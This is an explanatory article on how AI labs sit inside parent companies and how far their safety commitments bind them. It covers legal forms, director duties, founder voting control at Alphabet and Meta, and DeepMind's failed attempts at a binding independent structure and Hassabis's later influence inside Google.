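# AI labs inside large technology companies: how safety commitments hold up under competition

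## How an AI lab sits inside a technology company

An AI lab is an organisation that researches and builds AI models. Some of the labs that build frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, are standalone companies. Others belong to much larger companies that make most of their money from advertising, cloud computing or rockets. The larger company, called the parent company, owns the lab and controls its budget, computing power and staff contracts. Both labs and parents have made safety commitments, which are promises about how they will build, test, release or use AI.

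Google DeepMind, Google's AI unit, is the longest-running case. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Google bought the company in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. The founders sold on the basis of promises about how DeepMind's technology would be overseen and used, then spent years trying to make those promises binding. Alphabet, a holding company set up in 2015, owns all of Google, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both.

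The legal form of an AI lab affects who has the power to break its safety commitments, and therefore whether those commitments survive a bad quarter or a rival's launch.

### Five forms a lab can take

A **division** is a part of a company with no legal existence of its own. It has its own head and budget, but it cannot own property, sign a contract or sue. A promise that a company makes to its own division is therefore not a contract, because there is no second party to hold the company to it. Google DeepMind is run as a division of Google. A unit may also be a division on the organisation chart while a separate registered company employs some of its staff.

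A **subsidiary** is a separate company that the parent controls, usually by owning most or all of its shares. It signs its own contracts and carries its own debts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, became a subsidiary of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Nevada records list SpaceX as "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. A managing member is an owner that also runs the company, so SpaceX does not need to act through a separate board.

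An **Alphabet company** is a business that Alphabet holds alongside Google, with its own management. Alphabet calls such a business a "bet" and groups most of them in its accounts as "Other Bets". The example closest to DeepMind is Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis leads and which uses AI to look for new drugs. Waymo, the self-driving car business, shows how separate an Alphabet company can be. It has its own ownership units, which outsiders can buy. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) records that funds of the investment firm Kleiner Perkins invested about $120 million for less than 0.10 percent of Waymo. Alphabet's accounts once included DeepMind in Other Bets. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that Alphabet moved DeepMind to corporate costs from 2023 because other parts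 of the group were using its technology.

A lab **tied by investment** is legally independent but relies on a large company for money and often for computing power. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reports that Google paid the first $10 billion in April 2026, with $30 billion to follow if Anthropic meets performance milestones. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean launched a newer and smaller example, Discovery Loop, in August 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Google is a founding investor and its cloud supplier, so some of the investment will probably return to Google as cloud fees.

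In a **licence-and-hire deal**, a large company licenses a smaller company's technology and hires its leaders and key researchers without buying the company. Google made such a deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, in July 2025. Google took a non-exclusive licence, Windsurf's chief executive and some of its research staff joined Google DeepMind, and another firm, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Any safety commitments the smaller company has made stay with it, but the people who made them now work under their new employer's rules.

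### Which decisions the parent holds

The table shows the usual arrangement for each form. A contract can shift any of these powers, and the lab's founders have the most leverage to negotiate one before they sell.

| Form | Budget and computing power | Staff contracts and inventions | Release of a model | Head of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Parent sets both | Parent, or a company it owns, employs the staff and owns the inventions | Parent, which may delegate it | Parent appoints and removes |
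| Subsidiary | Parent, through its control of the subsidiary | Subsidiary holds them in its own name | Subsidiary's managers, whom the parent can replace | Parent, directly or through the board |
| Alphabet company | Alphabet, plus any outside investors | The company holds them in its own name | The company's managers, whom Alphabet can replace | Alphabet, through its control of the company |
| Tied by investment | Lab, within what investors and cloud suppliers agree to provide | Lab | Lab | Lab's own board |
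| Licence and hire | Hiring company | Hiring company for new work; the old company keeps and licenses its earlier inventions | Hiring company | Hiring company |

Employers almost everywhere own the inventions their staff make at work. British law gives them the inventions that staff make in the course of their normal duties, and American technology companies secure ownership through assignment clauses in employment contracts. The company therefore keeps the model when researchers leave in protest, although they take their skills with them.

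Google has recently used most of these powers. In April 2024 Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that all teams building models would now be in Google DeepMind, which would concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place". In the same note he moved one group of responsible-AI staff into Google DeepMind, reported that others had gone to a central Trust and Safety team, and announced that Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features. Two years later, Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into the division that handles public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

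The power to choose the lab's head is probably the most important of these powers, because the head speaks for the lab when the others are in dispute. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind and report to Pichai, while Hassabis would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis presented the change as his own decision. Kavukcuoglu's job covers Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, so the same person oversees both the building of the models and a main product that uses them. Pichai and Hassabis describe the chair's role as advisory.

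An investor has fewer of these powers, but it can influence a lab's pace without a vote by making $30 billion depend on milestones. The investor's safety policy also does not apply to the lab. Anthropic and Discovery Loop write their own rules instead of following the ones Google writes for its models.

### Directors' duties and founders' votes

A board of directors oversees the managers of a parent company. Alphabet is incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care (to inform themselves and act prudently) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests before their own). They do not owe these duties to users, the public or the staff of an AI lab, though they may consider those groups when doing so serves the company.

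Directors' legal duties do not require them to ship a product as soon as it will sell. Delaware courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and on proper information. A board that delays a model for two months of extra tests, on the ground that a disaster would cost the company far more, therefore has little to fear from its shareholders in court. The same deference protects a board that decides to postpone the tests. In most cases, then, the law leaves the choice to the board, and something else has to hold the company to its safety commitments.

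Giving a wholly owned subsidiary its own board also does little to protect safety commitments. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988) that the directors of such a subsidiary must run it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. British law is similar in that directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members (its owners), while having regard to employees, the community and the environment. If the parent is the only owner, a subsidiary's director has a weak legal basis for defying it on safety.

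Who the parent's directors are is a matter of votes, and at both Alphabet and Meta the founders have most of them. The device is the dual-class share structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares ten; a further type, Class C, has none. On 6 April 2026 Larry Page held 27.4 percent of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3 percent, according to Alphabet. Together that is 52.7 percent, although neither man has a majority alone. Their Class B shares make up only about 6 percent of all Alphabet shares, if one counts the 5,438 million Class C shares listed in Alphabet's *Form 10-K For the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). (Their full stake may be larger, because Alphabet does not include Class C shares in its table of who owns what.)

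Alphabet's shareholders elect every director each year and can remove any of them with or without cause. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Page and Brin can therefore choose the whole board if they vote alike. One shareholder proposal, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, listed on the website of the investor network PRI (Principles for Responsible Investment), calls for one vote per share within about seven years. It cannot pass unless at least one founder supports it or stays away.

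Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, has enough votes to decide a shareholder proposal alone. He held 60.8 percent of the votes on 1 April 2026, according to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), with about 13.5 percent of the shares. A proposal on the dual-class structure failed at the May 2026 meeting with 26.5 percent of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Everyone else had at most 39.2 percent of the votes, so if Zuckerberg followed his board's advice to vote against the proposal, at least two-thirds of the other votes cast were in favour.

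At the same meeting, a proposal for a report on the risks of how Meta gathers and uses data for AI got only 10.2 percent of the vote. By the same arithmetic, that is well under half of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's, so the proposal would very likely have failed under equal voting too. The results are therefore not evidence that outside shareholders push for AI safety and founders hold them back.

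Founder control could help or hurt a safety commitment. Meta's board defends the structure by saying it lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and a founder who cannot be voted out can delay a model even if the share price falls. Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent in the week of the 2026 leadership change, ITPro reported, but unhappy investors could not have replaced the board over it, even by voting together. A founder with that control can also drop the commitment, though it weakens the common excuse that shareholders left the company no choice.

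Managers also face pressure from their pay. In March 2026 Alphabet's board committee granted Pichai an award that includes roughly $300 million, at target value, in performance-based pay. The measures are Alphabet's share return relative to other large companies and the rise in value of Waymo and of Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery business. Safety is not one of the measures, though it may affect all of them in the long run.

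### What stands behind a safety commitment

Suppose a lab promises that outside experts will test each new frontier model before release. The promise could appear in four kinds of place, and how strongly it binds the lab would depend on which one.

If a lab promises in a contract to run safety tests, the other party can sue if the lab skips them. This is strong protection when that party is independent and wants the promise kept. It is much weaker between a parent company and a subsidiary it owns outright, because the parent controls both parties and can have the contract rewritten. Founders who sell their company can keep contractual rights in their own names, but they may have to sue their employer to enforce them.

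A company can make a safety promise part of how it makes decisions by writing the promise into its charter, the company's founding document, or by reserving a board seat for an outsider. Owners can usually amend a charter by vote, so it protects the promise only if someone other than the parent has enough votes to block the change. DeepMind's founders sought something of this kind in their talks with Google over independence.

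A **published policy** is a set of rules that a company writes for itself. The main type for frontier models is the frontier safety policy, which lists dangerous capabilities to test for and the steps the company will take when a model reaches them. Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. A company can revise its policy whenever it likes, but anyone can compare each version with the last and with what the company then does.

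A **public statement** is the least binding of the four. In his 2024 note, Pichai reminded staff that the year before, Google and other companies had "committed to a set of measures to develop AI safely and responsibly". A company that breaks such a statement mostly damages its reputation, though a regulator may be able to treat a false one as deception.

These kinds do not form a strict ranking. A contract that obliges a company to "take safety seriously" may achieve less than a policy with named tests and thresholds. It is more useful to ask three questions of any commitment, wherever it is written down:

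1. **Can the party bound by it change it alone?** If so, it records what the company currently intends, and the intention may change with the management. For a commitment by a lab, it also matters whether the parent can change it over the lab's head.
2. **Can an outsider see whether it was kept?** A promise to test before release is checkable if the company publishes the results with dates. A promise that an internal committee will "consider" the risks is nearly impossible to check from outside.
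3. **Was it kept when that cost something?** A company that keeps a promise to test when no rival is close and the tests take a day has shown very little. The informative cases are those where keeping the promise meant a late launch, a lost customer or a lost employee.

The third question is the hardest to answer because a company has reason to keep such cases private, and a recent commitment may not have faced one yet. If it hasn't, there is no record to judge it by, but that doesn't mean the company has broken it.

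### Four views, and where DeepMind stands

People who want labs to keep their safety commitments disagree about how to ensure this. Some think a lab needs a legal structure its parent cannot overrule, because whoever can overrule a commitment will do so once it hurts the business. Others think influence from within works better, so safety-minded people should stay close to the models and the executives and make themselves too valuable to ignore. Some would leave responsibility with the parent, which has the money, the products and the legal exposure, and can apply one standard to all its products. Others trust only law, because it can bind every competitor at once and no company can waive it.

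DeepMind has been through enough changes of position to test all four views against one lab.

| Date | What happened | Position afterwards | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Founding in London | Independent company | Demis Hassabis |
| 2014 | Sale to Google | Owned by Google; among Alphabet's Other Bets after the 2015 reorganisation | Demis Hassabis |
| April 2023 | Merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research team | Google DeepMind, a unit of Google | Demis Hassabis |
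| August 2026 | Change of leadership | Still a unit of Google | Koray Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai; Hassabis is chair |

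## The case for a lab its parent cannot overrule, and DeepMind's attempt to become one

For years after selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, its founders wanted more than a promise from Google about how it would use their technology. Singh reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) that they believed no single company should control anything as powerful as AGI. So they asked Google to give up some of its power over the lab, permanently and in writing.

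### Why a sincere promise may not last

The case for such a structure holds even if the parent is honest. Suppose a parent promises in good faith that its lab will finish all safety tests before it releases a model. At first, keeping the promise costs almost no revenue, because the lab has nothing to sell. If the research goes well, a month's delay starts to cost significant revenue and gives rivals a month to catch up. The penalty for skipping the tests, some bad press and a few resignations, may not have changed much in the meantime.

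Suppose, for illustration, that breaking the promise would cost the parent $1 billion in any year, and that keeping it costs $50 million in the first year, doubling each year after that. Keeping the promise is cheaper for the first five years. In the sixth year it costs $1.6 billion, so even a parent that made the promise sincerely would save $600 million by breaking it.

The argument works only if the gain from breaking the promise grows faster than the penalty, which is not certain. A company with billions of users has more to lose from a disaster than a small one, and courts and regulators may raise the penalty as the technology becomes more important. The argument is strongest where the harm would fall on people outside the company, or come years after the managers who caused it had left, because the parent then loses little.

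A company's managers also change. New chief executives may not know why their predecessors made a promise, and they have their own targets to meet.

A more detailed contract would offer limited protection, because nobody in 2014 could list all the decisions an owner of AGI would face. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever the contracts about it leave open, which they called a residual right of control. If they are right, the parent still decides everything its contract with the lab does not cover, however long that contract is. The founders would therefore need some of the ownership, or at least some of the votes that come with it.

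One objection is that a parent that cannot overrule the lab's directors also cannot correct their mistakes. Independent directors may be careless, or wrong about which research is dangerous. Supporters of a binding structure have to believe that such mistakes would be rarer or less harmful than those of an owner under commercial pressure. That is plausible for decisions about when to release a product, where the owner's interest is obvious, but less plausible for technical questions, which outsiders usually know the least about.

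Timing is also a problem. A parent is most willing to give up control before it knows what the technology is worth, but that is when the lab has the least money and most needs a buyer.

### What the parent would have to give up

A parent company can overrule its AI lab unless the lab has independent votes, secure funding, ownership of its technology and a right to leave.

A lab has independent votes when people whom the parent cannot appoint or dismiss hold enough votes to settle safety questions and block changes to the rules. A wholly owned subsidiary can hardly offer this, because its directors must serve the parent. British law provides a way round this, because directors must also pursue any purposes the company has beyond benefiting its members. Nonprofits are commonly set up as companies limited by guarantee, which have no shares and pay no dividends. Each member promises a small sum,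 often £1, towards the company's debts if it fails, and no member has a stake that could rise in value.

A lab's money and computing power are secure if the parent has already handed them over, or must provide them regardless of what the lab decides. A parent that sets the budget every year can overrule the lab's board without a vote by cutting the budget until the board gives way.

The lab must also own its models, code and patents. Otherwise the parent can give the model to another team and release it over the independent directors' objections.

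A right to leave would let the lab separate from its parent without permission, at a price fixed in advance, and take its staff and technology with it. This matters most when a funding agreement runs out. A lab that cannot leave has to negotiate the next agreement with its parent, the only company that can fund it, and the parent can demand changes to the other three protections in return.

### What Google agreed to in 2014

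Most of what the public knows about DeepMind's attempt comes from two journalists. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that the talks had failed, and wrote about them again in her book *Supremacy* (2024). Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) gives a much fuller account of the negotiations. The magazine Colossus published an excerpt from it in March 2026.

Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to a 2026 review of *The Infinity Machine* on the personal blog tianpan.co. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby works, describes Hassabis on its page for the book as "furiously critical" of Silicon Valley in their conversations. Mallaby's account is therefore probably reliable on what Hassabis wanted, and less so on why Google refused. Olson drew on Legg and on people who had worked at DeepMind, so her account also leans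 towards the lab's side.

DeepMind sold itself to Google because it was short of money and in danger of losing its scientists. Peter Thiel, an early investor, had decided by late 2012 that investing more would be too expensive, according to *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong. The post also says that Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked having to raise money. Olson told the podcast Keen On America that large technology companies were offering DeepMind's researchers two or three times their salaries.

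In Olson's account, Facebook offered $800 million for DeepMind. The founders wanted an ethics board whose independent members would have legal control of AGI if DeepMind ever built it. Mark Zuckerberg refused and Google accepted, so they sold to Google for $650 million. (Singh puts the price at "more than $500 million".) If Olson's figures are right and the two offers were otherwise alike, the founders and their investors gave up $150 million to get the board. That suggests they took the promise of a board seriously, although they may have had other reasons to prefer Google. Google also made a promise about military uses, and DeepMind's staff later tried to enforce it.

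In 2019, *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, made a more specific claim, which 9to5Google summarises in *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. In the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind reportedly signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. The magazine did not know who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

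All of this comes from one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, who said that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Even if that person described the contract accurately, the backing may have been weaker than that. Once the sale closed, Google controlled both parties and could have had the contract rewritten, unless the founders had signed in their own names or the contract gave the board's members a right to enforce it. English law allows such a right, and once the members have relied on it, the parties normally can't cancel it without their consent. Outsiders don't have the text, so they can't tell whether the agreement had such a clause or was under English law.

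The agreement also depended on someone deciding that a system was AGI. Researchers disagree on what the term means, and an owner with billions at stake would have a strong incentive to deny that its latest model qualified. Until someone made that decision, Google could use whatever DeepMind made. By 2019, 9to5Google noted, DeepMind's work was helping to manage energy use in Google's data centres and adjust screen brightness on Android phones.

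The sale therefore gave DeepMind a possible claim to two of the four protections, independent votes and ownership of its technology, but only if it built AGI. It had no secure funding and, as far as anyone has reported, no right to leave. Once the founders and their investors signed, the power to refuse terms passed from them to Google.

### The ethics board meets at SpaceX

The ethics board's only known meeting took place in August 2015 at Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to Mallaby. Musk had been one of DeepMind's first investors. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) also describes a first and only meeting there, and says those present included Larry Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless.

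Olson said the board "never actually happened", but her remark was unscripted, and she gave the wrong year for the sale in the same interview. The accounts also differ less than they seem to, since a board that met once and then lapsed did not oversee anything.

OpenAI launched four months later as a rival to Google's AI work, and its announcement named Musk and Hoffman among its funders. Olson told Hendrix in *The Race for AI Supremacy* (2024) that Google's purchase of DeepMind was one of Musk's reasons for starting OpenAI. Google could reasonably have hesitated to show its most advanced research to people who were about to finance a competitor.

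Independent directors for an AI lab's board are hard to find, because people who know enough about AI to serve and are prominent enough to resist a company like Google have often invested in AI themselves. A binding structure would need rules on conflicts of interest and a way to replace directors who break them, and someone other than the parent would have to apply those rules.

In 2015, DeepMind lacked a board with a fixed membership, a schedule of meetings and the power to call meetings. Google did not need a vote or a lawsuit to be rid of the outsiders, because no second meeting took place.

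### Project Mario

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced the reorganisation that created Alphabet. Google's side businesses could now become separate companies under Alphabet, so DeepMind's founders could ask for the same and more. The talks that followed were known inside DeepMind as Project Mario.

Alphabet can replace the managers of an ordinary Alphabet company, so becoming one would not have made DeepMind independent enough. In Mallaby's account, the founders proposed a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and outsiders. By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal, most of which usually has no legal force until the parties sign full contracts.

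Sundar Pichai, who had become chief executive of Google in the reorganisation, objected, and DeepMind did not get its independence. Google had particular doubts about outside directors. It also stood to lose from the change, because an independent DeepMind could have charged Google for research it was already funding, or refused to share that research.

Page had the formal authority to overrule Pichai. He was chief executive of Alphabet until December 2019, and he and Sergey Brin held most of the shareholder votes. There is no public record of Page using that authority to push the plan through. The 2016 proposal would have given DeepMind independent votes, but DeepMind's founders could not make it a contract without Alphabet's consent.

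The founders also looked for money elsewhere. Mallaby reports that they planned to raise $5 billion and that Hoffman pledged $1 billion of his own money. The full sum, more than seven times what Google paid for the company, would have freed DeepMind from Google's budget but would not have given it back its technology. Alphabet owned the company and could refuse to sell or license the code and patents, in which case the founders would have had to leave and start again without them. They also still had to find investors for the other $4 billion.

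The plan then changed to something close to a nonprofit, which Mallaby calls a "global interest company" and Olson a "global interest corporation". British law has no such form, so the lawyers would have had to build it from an existing one, such as a company limited by guarantee. In her interview with Hendrix, Olson compared the planned company to a charity or a United Nations body. DeepMind approached Barack Obama, Al Gore and people connected with the UN and various universities about joining its ethics board, and Olson says some of them agreed.

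In 2018 a second term sheet provided for $15 billion over ten years. It came closest of all the versions to meeting the four requirements, because it combined a new structure with a long commitment of money. The sum was 23 times the price Google paid for DeepMind in 2014 and averaged $1.5 billion a year. That would not have stayed ample, though it may have looked so in 2018. In a single month of 2026, Google paid the first $10 billion of its planned investment in Anthropic. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to ask for more money long before the ten years were up, and without a right to leave, it would have had little bargaining power.

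The $15 billion would also have been secure only if Alphabet had to pay each year's share regardless of what DeepMind's board decided. If Alphabet could withhold a payment whenever it disliked a decision, its three directors would have had far more influence than their three votes gave them. The term sheet did not become a final agreement, and Alphabet again had the power to refuse one.

During the same period, Google showed how much power it already had over DeepMind. In 2018 it moved DeepMind's commercial health work into a new Google health division. 9to5Google noted that the move led to fears about the privacy of patients' data. DeepMind had appointed a panel of independent reviewers for the health work in 2016, and the panel closed after the move. Its members could criticise DeepMind's work and publish their findings, but they had no vote on who ran it.

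In late April 2021, Hassabis told staff by video call that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Singh's summary of Olson's report. The founders had asked instead for outsiders with legal control. DeepMind had none of the four protections, and nobody outside Google could veto anything.

Singh explains Google's decision in financial terms. Google had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so a partial spin-off or a nonprofit form made no financial sense. The founders had feared a somewhat different motive, that Google would tighten its hold because the technology had become too valuable to share. The two motives are hard to separate, since a company that covers a lab's losses for seven years presumably expects to get something valuable from it.

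Olson and Mallaby both describe years of talks about a nonprofit-like structure with outsiders on the board, which Google refused. Mallaby is the source for the make-up of the 3-3-3 board, the $5 billion plan, Hoffman's pledge and the $15 billion, and Olson is the source for the approach to Obama and Gore. These details deserve more caution than the points on which the two agree, because each depends on the memories of people who wanted the plan to succeed.

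DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company behind the lab, still has directors with legal duties of their own. In their statement for the 2024 financial year, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, the directors said they intended to promote "the long-term success of the Company", which is the ordinary duty of a British director. Under the legal form the founders wanted, they would have had a duty to serve a public purpose instead.

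DeepMind's remaining independence is informal, so Google can withdraw it at any time, and people disagree about how much is left. Engineers told Fortune that the firewall between DeepMind and Google might be breaking down after Hassabis gave up running the lab (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

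### Whether the 3-3-3 board could have outvoted Alphabet

Alphabet would have had three of the nine directors. Whether they could have lost an important vote depends on the size of the majority required, which no public source gives. The table shows what would happen under three common majority rules if all nine directors voted and Alphabet's three opposed a proposal from DeepMind's three.

| Majority required | Votes needed | Outsiders DeepMind would need | Could Alphabet block alone? |
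|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5 | 2 of 3 | No |
| Two-thirds | 6 | All 3 | No, but one outsider's support would be enough |
| Three-quarters | 7 | All 3, plus one Alphabet director | Yes |

Under a simple majority, the outsiders would have settled every dispute between the lab and its parent. Either side could have won with two outsiders' support, so it mattered greatly who chose them. If Alphabet had a veto over their appointment, it could have kept out anyone likely to oppose it. But Alphabet would have had good reason to say the board was not truly independent if DeepMind's founders alone chose them.

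Investors who accept a minority of board seats usually ask for a list of decisions that need their consent, such as selling the company or taking on large debts. Alphabet, with $15 billion at stake, would almost certainly have wanted such a list. If the list had included releasing a model or licensing technology to a competitor, the other six directors could not have overruled Alphabet on the questions they were there to decide.

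A board also answers to the company's members. Under British law the members can dismiss a director by a simple majority and change the company's rules by a majority of three-quarters. If Alphabet had stayed the only member, it could have dismissed the six directors who outvoted it. The 3-3-3 board's decisions would have bound Alphabet only if outsiders also had enough of the members' votes to block such dismissals.

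If DeepMind had won all these points, the board could have decided what DeepMind researched, what it published, when it stopped training a model and to whom it licensed the result. The board could not have made Alphabet pay more than agreed, or taken back technology that Google was already using. It would have had no say over Google Brain, which stayed separate from DeepMind until 2023. Researchers at Google, not DeepMind, published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. A binding structure for DeepMind would have left Google free to build such models elsewhere in the company under whatever rules it chose.

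### What the founders lost by selling first

Before the sale, the founders and their investors owned DeepMind. Facebook and Google made offers, and Olson told Hendrix that Musk also tried to buy it with Tesla stock. The founders could refuse any bidder that rejected their terms, and they turned Facebook down.

After the sale to Google, DeepMind's founders were employees negotiating with their employer. Their main remaining threat was to resign and take colleagues with them, and the plan to raise $5 billion made that threat more believable. It would still have been hard to carry out, because Google would have kept the code and patents, and a new company would have needed its own computing power and perhaps years to rebuild what they had left behind.

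Delay also helped Alphabet more than it helped the founders. Throughout the talks, DeepMind kept doing research for Alphabet under the arrangement Alphabet preferred.

Olson says that Page gave DeepMind a good deal of independence because he trusted Hassabis and shared his interest in AGI, and that Hassabis lost his link to the top of the company when Page stepped down. This is the best evidence in DeepMind's history for the worry about changing managers, because the lab's independence depended on Page's opinion of Hassabis, and nothing obliged Page's successor to share it.

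DeepMind's founders could have asked Google for more in 2014. They might have kept a special share with a veto over certain decisions, licensed their technology instead of selling the company, or reserved the right to buy DeepMind back at a fixed price if Google broke its word. Any of these would have been stronger than an ethics board without a fixed place in the company. But Facebook had refused even the ethics board, DeepMind was short of money, and its researchers could earn far more elsewhere. Tougher demands might have left the founders without a buyer, so they may have got about as much as they could.

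### A structure that never came into force

Alphabet never agreed to a binding structure for DeepMind, so DeepMind's history is weak evidence that such structures do not work, though it is sometimes taken as proof. The 2014 ethics board existed in some form and failed, but it lacked the protections that were supposed to make a structure binding. The 3-3-3 board and the global interest company got no further than term sheets.

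After the sale, every version of the structure that DeepMind's founders sought needed the consent of the company whose power it would have limited. They did not get that consent in about six years, even with a sympathetic chief executive at Alphabet for most of that time, a billion-dollar pledge from outside and prominent people willing to serve. A lab with less bargaining power would probably do worse. Founders who want this kind of protection therefore need to secure it before they sell, or keep control of the lab. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit whose board had legal control, is a better test of what happens to such a structure once it exists.

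It is harder to say what independence would have changed. Before 2021 DeepMind was mainly a research lab, and few of its decisions set safety directly against revenue. An independent board might have stopped Google from taking over the health work, but that case concerned privacy more than dangerous AI. The harder decisions came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Google was hurrying to catch up. An independent board could have told DeepMind to take its time. But with $1.5 billion a year and no certain access to Google's computers, DeepMind might not have been building frontier models by then, in which case its board would have been overseeing systems that mattered less and less. Hassabis later came to favour influence from within Google.

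## The case for influence from within

Project Mario, the talks over DeepMind's independence, ended in 2021 without an agreement. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis and Suleyman each later came to believe that it was wrong to rely on a binding structure. On this view, rules written years ahead set limits in the wrong places and a board may fail in a crisis, so a leader whom the company trusts and who is present when it makes decisions can do more.

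The argument is a serious one, though both men had a motive to believe it. Hassabis was staying at Google and Suleyman later went to run Microsoft AI, so each was working inside a large company without the protections he had once asked for.

### Presence instead of a veto

DeepMind's reported ethics agreement with Google covered only AGI, but most of the safety questions Google has faced since then concern chatbots and coding tools that it does not call AGI. Even if Google had fully kept the agreement, the ethics board would have had no say over those products. Unlike a rule written in advance, the head of a lab can respond to what a model does even if no one foresaw it.

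Suppose tests on a Thursday suggest that a new model, due to launch the following Tuesday, could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Outside directors would have to understand the result, judge whether the test was sound and agree on a response over a weekend, while relying on managers who want to launch. The head of the lab probably knows who ran the test and how often it gives false alarms. He can also ask for something smaller than a cancelled launch, such as removing one feature or limiting the model to a few customers for a month, which other executives will accept more readily than a veto.

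Many choices that affect safety come too early or are too small to reach a board. The head of a lab decides which research to prioritize and whom to hire and promote. Over several years, those choices may matter more than any single launch.

A leader who uses this kind of influence too often loses it. If an executive objects to every launch, colleagues will start planning launches without him, so he has to choose a few to oppose and go along with the rest. Outsiders can't tell whether an executive who goes along is saving his influence for an important dispute or has stopped objecting altogether, and he may not be sure himself.

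### What the 2023 merger gave Hassabis

Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, tested the view. Google made Hassabis chief executive of the new unit. Alba and Love reported that people inside Google had typically seen DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. After the merger, Hassabis ran the division "responsible for AI efforts across the company", as Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge put it in 2023.

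In one respect, staying inside Google was better than independence, which would have left Google Brain outside Demis Hassabis's control. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's other AI research, moved out of management and became chief scientist. Briefly's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI*, a short news summary, reports that Hassabis leads more than 6,000 staff.

Hassabis's authority grew again in 2024. That February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it had drawn 1940s German soldiers as Black and Asian. Hassabis demanded more control after this failure and got it, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). By the end of the year, Pichai had given him the remaining model-building teams and the Gemini app team, which had previously reported to the head of search.

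Hassabis had weaker control over computing power. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that Google's chips had become so valuable that its own AI researchers had to wait in line for them, while Google made deals to share chips with Anthropic and Meta. The merger also left some of Google's safety work outside his control. Alba and Love reported that responsible AI would stay in Google Research, which went to another executive, James Manyika. Pichai moved some of those staff to Hassabis a year later.

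Google gave Hassabis this authority to speed up its AI work, which made the executive best placed to argue for delaying a model also responsible for delivering it. Pichai said in 2023 that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". That same week, Google employees told Bloomberg that the company was making compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. By August 2026, the unit supplied the models behind AI answers in Google's search engine and an app with more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis.

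That combination could still help safety. A lab head who has delivered four models on time may find it easier to ask for a delay to the fifth than a safety officer who has never shipped anything. But unlike the safety officer, he would also have to answer for missed targets and deal with impatient colleagues.

### What Hassabis did with his authority

The best-documented case of Hassabis persuading Google to give something up concerns AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind published about 200 million predicted structures for free. Hassabis told a Stanford audience that they would have been "hugely valuable to keep proprietary", according to the transcript in McDowell (2026). He said the discussion was easy because Google's executives also loved science, and he doubted that every company would have made the same choice.

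AlphaFold is evidence that a trusted founder can get a parent company to forgo revenue. It is weaker evidence about safety commitments, because the decision was whether to share a scientific result, and Google's main business did not depend on selling protein structures. DeepMind also made that decision before its merger with Google Brain, when it had few products to deliver.

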